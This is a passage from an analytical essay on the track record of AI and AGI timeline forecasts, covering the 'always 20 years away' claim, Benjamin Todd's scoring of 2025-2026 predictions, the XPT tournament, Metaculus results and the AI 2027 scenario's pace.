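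The predicted dates also depend on who chooses to publish a prediction. AI Impacts found that surveys of similar people gave dates about ten years later than those in the collection, probably because people with exciting views are more likely to publish them. The forecasters also came from a narrow group. By Muehlhauser's count, 46 of the 65 predictions came from early AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or one blogger's interviews in 2011 and 2012.

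### What a receding date would prove

People often say that AGI has been 20 years away for 60 years. If that were true, it would suggest that forecasters learned little from events, but it wouldn't show that they were irrational or that AGI would never come.

AI Impacts points out that some reasonable forecasts look the same however much time passes. Suppose someone thinks there is a 3.4% chance of AGI arriving in any given year, provided it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it arrives within 20 years is then 50%. If a year passes without AGI, the yearly chance is still 3.4%, so the median date moves a year later and remains 20 years away.

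If the 3.4% annual chance had been right since 1966, the chance of reaching 2026 without AGI would have been only 12.5%. Sixty years without AGI are therefore some evidence that the annual chance was lower. But they are stronger evidence about the 1970s than about the 2030s, because developers now have vastly more computing power and money. Simon's chess forecast also shows that an event can still happen after its predicted date has passed.

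The saying doesn't fit the record very well. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Muehlhauser's sources contain only three published predictions of it by individuals between 1971 and 1992. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that imitated a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. AI researchers warned of an "AI winter" in 1984, when that boom was near its peak.

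Forecasters have also moved the predicted date earlier in recent years. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median predicted wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) shrank by 27 years between 2016 and 2024. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, found that most of the forecasters it follows moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. These forecasters were clearly responding to something, but the earlier dates may still be wrong.

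Forecasters don't always respond correctly to new evidence. During 2025 the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033, and 80,000 Hours gives two reasons. Training models to reason about mathematics and code mostly hadn't made them good at untidy tasks such as booking a flight, as people had hoped. Also, more than two-thirds of the gain from reasoning models seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and there weren't enough chips to keep increasing that time. Many people therefore expected slower progress in 2026. Their reasons were sensible, but Epoch AI's capabilities index kept rising at the faster rate that had begun in 2024. 80,000 Hours had warned that companies tend to find something new to scale up when an old method runs out.

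### Scoring the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

The most detailed recent comparison is Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours and sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

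| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (mathematics) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
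| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel about both tests, so the typical forecast was even further off. He did better on time horizons. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought that was on track. Of his five formal forecasts, three were within the range he had given and two were much too low.

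The largest miss was in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize, in about 2054. AI solved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

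Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. Progress on a test usually follows an S-shaped curve, where going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees only a gain of two percentage points will expect another small gain and badly underestimate the next score.

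The scoring has limits because Todd graded himself and chose what to include, and he says he rushed his forecasts for the panel. Most of the misses also concern tests that a computer can mark, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasters were much more accurate about the wider economy, where most, including Todd, expected no large effects on output or employment by now. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, had said that models were becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful at the rate sceptics predict. Revenue, however, grew faster than even most optimists expected.

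Todd suggests that if company leaders say something will happen in six months, it should be expected in six to 18. 80,000 Hours had already judged the leaders to be "among the most right about recent progress", but that isn't independent support, given Todd's role there. Musk's date for AI smarter than any one human slipped by a year between April 2024 and January 2026. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years took one to three times as long, as Todd's rule allows, AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. However, the rule covers only short forecasts, and nobody has tested it over such a long period.

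### How well has *AI 2027* done?

Todd reports that the AI Futures Project estimates events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in its own scenario, *AI 2027*. That makes the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts he considers. At that pace, counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the superhuman coder forecast for March 2027 would arrive between late May and the end of December 2027. The superhuman AI researcher forecast for August 2027 would arrive between November 2027 and August 2028.

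A single figure for the pace hides large differences. *AI 2027* had the leading company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. METR estimates that AI is also contributing to research sooner than in the scenario. But if Naam's calculation is right, the scenario greatly overestimates the length of real tasks that agents can complete. Someone who gave more weight to real work would grade *AI 2027* much lower.

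The scenario's events so far are mostly better agents, more investment and more revenue, which many people expected in some form. Its boldest predictions, fully automated research and superintelligence, come later, so a good score for 2025 and 2026 provides little evidence about them.

### Larger groups of forecasters

One person's choices have less effect on scores that cover many people. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes to their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

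One of their questions was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to the institute's later scoring, the median superforecaster had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and the median expert 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both forecasts were far off, though the experts' was closer, as in Todd's comparison.

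Open Philanthropy summarises an analysis of a larger sample, 152 AI questions on Metaculus whose answers are now known. Of these, 64 were yes-or-no questions and 88 were about dates or quantities. Metaculus users did significantly better than chance on both kinds, but worse than they did on the site's questions overall.

### From test scores next year to AGI in ten years

A forecaster can be right about next year and still be badly wrong about the next decade. If one forecaster expects AI's time horizon to double every four months and another expects it to double every seven, their predictions differ by a factor of 2.4 after a year. A single measurement could fit both, since METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range. After ten years, the predictions would differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

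Several accurate forecasts may also amount to only one piece of evidence. Scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks all rose when the same few companies released better models, so a forecaster who expected one of them to rise quickly would probably have been right about all three. Mistakes can also share a cause, so the many forecasts that were too low in 2025 don't show that forecasters will always be too cautious. Todd says he corrected his errors by the end of that year and did better afterwards. He could because the results came in within months, but someone who forecasts AGI in 2036 may have to wait ten years to learn whether they were right.

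Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined old forecasts that covered ten years or more and found it hard to learn much from them, partly because people had often stated them too vaguely to score.

The biggest difficulty is that a test may not measure what AGI requires. In the 1950s and 1960s, some AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would capture the core of human intelligence. A 1982 article in *Fortune* used the term "first-step fallacy" for a similar mistake, seeing a simple program work and concluding that it is a step towards a truly intelligent one. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but a forecaster who had predicted the exact year would still have known almost nothing about when a computer could run a business or do a scientist's job.
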